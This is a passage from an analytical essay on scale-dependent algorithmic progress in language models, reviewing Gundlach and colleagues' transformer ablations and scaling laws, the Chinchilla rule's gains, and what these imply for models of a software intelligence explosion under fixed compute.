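Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to account for an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. First they removed modern components one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. No single component reduced the compute needed by as much as 2x. Moving the normalisation layers before the main calculations reduced it by 1.87x, a better training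 algorithm by 1.67x and rotary embeddings by 1.44x.

The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T.

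Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute rose, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. Its advantage was 7.9x at the weaker of two performance levels and 29x at the stronger. Later changes to the transformer hardly affected its exponent, so their benefit stayed about the same at every size they tested.

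The other improvement whose value depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published one rule in 2020, and in 2022 the Chinchilla study replaced it with another that calls for more data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching. It gives almost exactly 1x at 10^19 operations, so a laboratory comparing the two rules at that scale would have seen no difference. The gain rises to 1.2x at 10^20, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18x at 10^24.

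The gains multiply to about 3,360x when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The transformer contributes 352x, the Chinchilla rule 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x, including a 2x gain from mixture of experts that the paper took from the literature. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the total.

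The next table combines these gains with Barnett's estimates of the compute used to develop each improvement, a comparison he suggests for future work.

| Improvement | Operations used to develop it | Gain in small runs | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | About 6x | 352x |
| Rotary embeddings | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1.44x | About the same |
| RMSNorm (simpler normalisation) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09x | About the same |
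| SwiGLU (a change inside each layer) | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17x | About the same |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05 × 10^23 | None at 10^19 operations | 3.7x |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule are both worth much more at large scale, but the Chinchilla study used about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer study. The Chinchilla rule is the best example here of an improvement that small runs missed, but size was only one reason for Kaplan and colleagues' mistake. Later studies also traced the mistake to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to a setting the team kept the same in every run. A careful researcher could have corrected both in small experiments.

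### Slow progress at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain at small scale of about 76x from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5x a year. This includes estimates from the literature for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenization. The frontier total of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, leaves out data and tokenization. Including them would raise it to about 16,000x, or 2.4x a year, and would close most of the gap with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x.

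The frontier figure is far less certain than the small-scale one. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the researchers extrapolated by a factor of about 60,000. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the fit fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. LSTMs might also scale better with more tuning, since few people have studied how to scale them up. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence for scale-dependent progress conclusive. That seems right for the scales Gundlach and colleagues tested, but the size of the effect at the frontier is still a guess.

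Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, and showed the transformer's advantage growing with scale. They already knew which design to test and how to tune it, which the transformer's inventors didn't. But if their extrapolation is right, small experiments can reveal an improvement that matters mainly in large training runs.

Scale-dependence also complicates measuring software efficiency. Suppose a developer uses the same transformer design every year and only enlarges the training run. Its models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM of equal performance, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but they show no gain relative to the previous year's design. Without any new idea, the 63% annual gain compounds to about 19-fold from 2017 to 2023.

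With fixed chips, that part of progress would stop. Takeoff models that take the growth of A from the historical record include that part as a product of research, so they may overestimate r. However, the small-scale rate of 1.5x a year would be the wrong forecast for a laboratory with fixed chips, because the laboratory would still have a large, constant supply of compute. A new algorithm as good as the transformer would deliver its full large-scale gain as soon as the laboratory adopted it.

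This may be why people draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) says such algorithms can be part of a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. According to the paper, they are only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future.

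### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale-dependence could do to an explosion. The usual model sets capability equal to effective compute, A · T, where T is frontier training compute (K_tra in earlier sections). They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms that researchers know about. Capability rises in proportion to A until A reaches T. Above that point, the laboratory has too little training compute to benefit from better algorithms, and capability stays at T².

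Suppose a laboratory starts with A at 25 and T at 100, in arbitrary units.

| Stage | A | T | Capability, usual model | Capability, min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Algorithms improve fourfold | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms improve another tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Training compute doubles | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
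| Training compute rises another fivefold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tenfold improvement in the third row does not increase capability when the laboratory makes it. Once training compute starts growing again, each doubling quadruples capability, because the larger run also benefits from previously unused algorithms. By the last row, capability has reached the level in the usual model.

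The laboratory can't use its spare algorithms to save compute either. It originally needed 100 units of compute to reach a capability of 2,500. Better algorithms can reduce this to 50, since 50 × 50 is 2,500, but no algorithm can reduce it further. Software efficiency would therefore stop at twice its starting value, however many discoveries the AI researchers made.

This breaks the feedback loop behind an explosion, because better algorithms no longer lead to better or cheaper AI researchers. Progress can then accelerate only if φ is above 1. The same condition applies when experiments must be near-frontier and labour and experiments are complements, but in this model it applies for any σ, and extra experiments wouldn't relax it.

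Gundlach and colleagues' results don't support a limit this strict. They found that algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year even in very small runs, where a strict limit would eventually have stopped progress. The transformer's advantage shrank in smaller runs but was still about sixfold in the smallest they compared.

### Whether developers chose algorithms that need scale

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past algorithms may favour large runs because developers were planning large runs. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for algorithms that work best with this year's compute. If its compute stopped growing, it might look for and find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett similarly expects that strict compute caps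 would push researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop and suit smaller systems.

If this is right, the rate of 1.5x a year underestimates what research could achieve at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested algorithms that researchers kept using as training runs grew, not the ones those researchers would have found if they had spent the decade trying to improve small models.

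DeepSeek is a partial test because export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that the final run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The chip shortage seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. But Josephson classes the company's most important innovations as compute-dependent, and the V3 run was still enormous by the standards of most laboratories.

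Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of whether AI agents could do this kind of research. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The test covered only one task and one generation of agents, and the human contributors had already made the easier improvements. Still, it suggests that, in 2026, small-scale discoveries by AI agents couldn't simply replace the gains from growing compute.

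### Finding an improvement and using it

Better extrapolation from small runs would help a laboratory that can't run enough experiments to learn which of its ideas work. If the laboratory already knows what works but can't train a model large enough to benefit, it needs a larger training run or a different algorithm that works at smaller scale, and better extrapolation doesn't help.

Using chips to address one problem leaves fewer for the other. A laboratory that uses 90% of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, could stop experimenting and make its final run ten times larger. If it had a stock of unused algorithms, its capability in the min(A, T) model would rise up to 100-fold, but only once, and afterwards it would have no chips left for experiments. Freezing the size of frontier runs would leave more compute for experiments, but if the best algorithms need scale,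 the laboratory would give up part of their value. Under the strict model, better algorithms could never make up for a smaller run, however fast research became.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might reduce performance at small scale but improve it at large scale, so limited compute could prevent researchers from discovering it as well as from using it. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company short of compute couldn't test such an algorithm even if it had one.

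Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales to help tell the problems apart. Each year, a company could retrain small, medium and large models with its latest methods and compare the results with the previous year's. If the gains were similar at every size, a fixed training budget would do little to limit the benefit from new algorithms. If the gains appeared only in the largest models, the company could check whether it had predicted them accurately from small runs. If it had, that would mean it can find such algorithms with small runs but needs large runs to use them.
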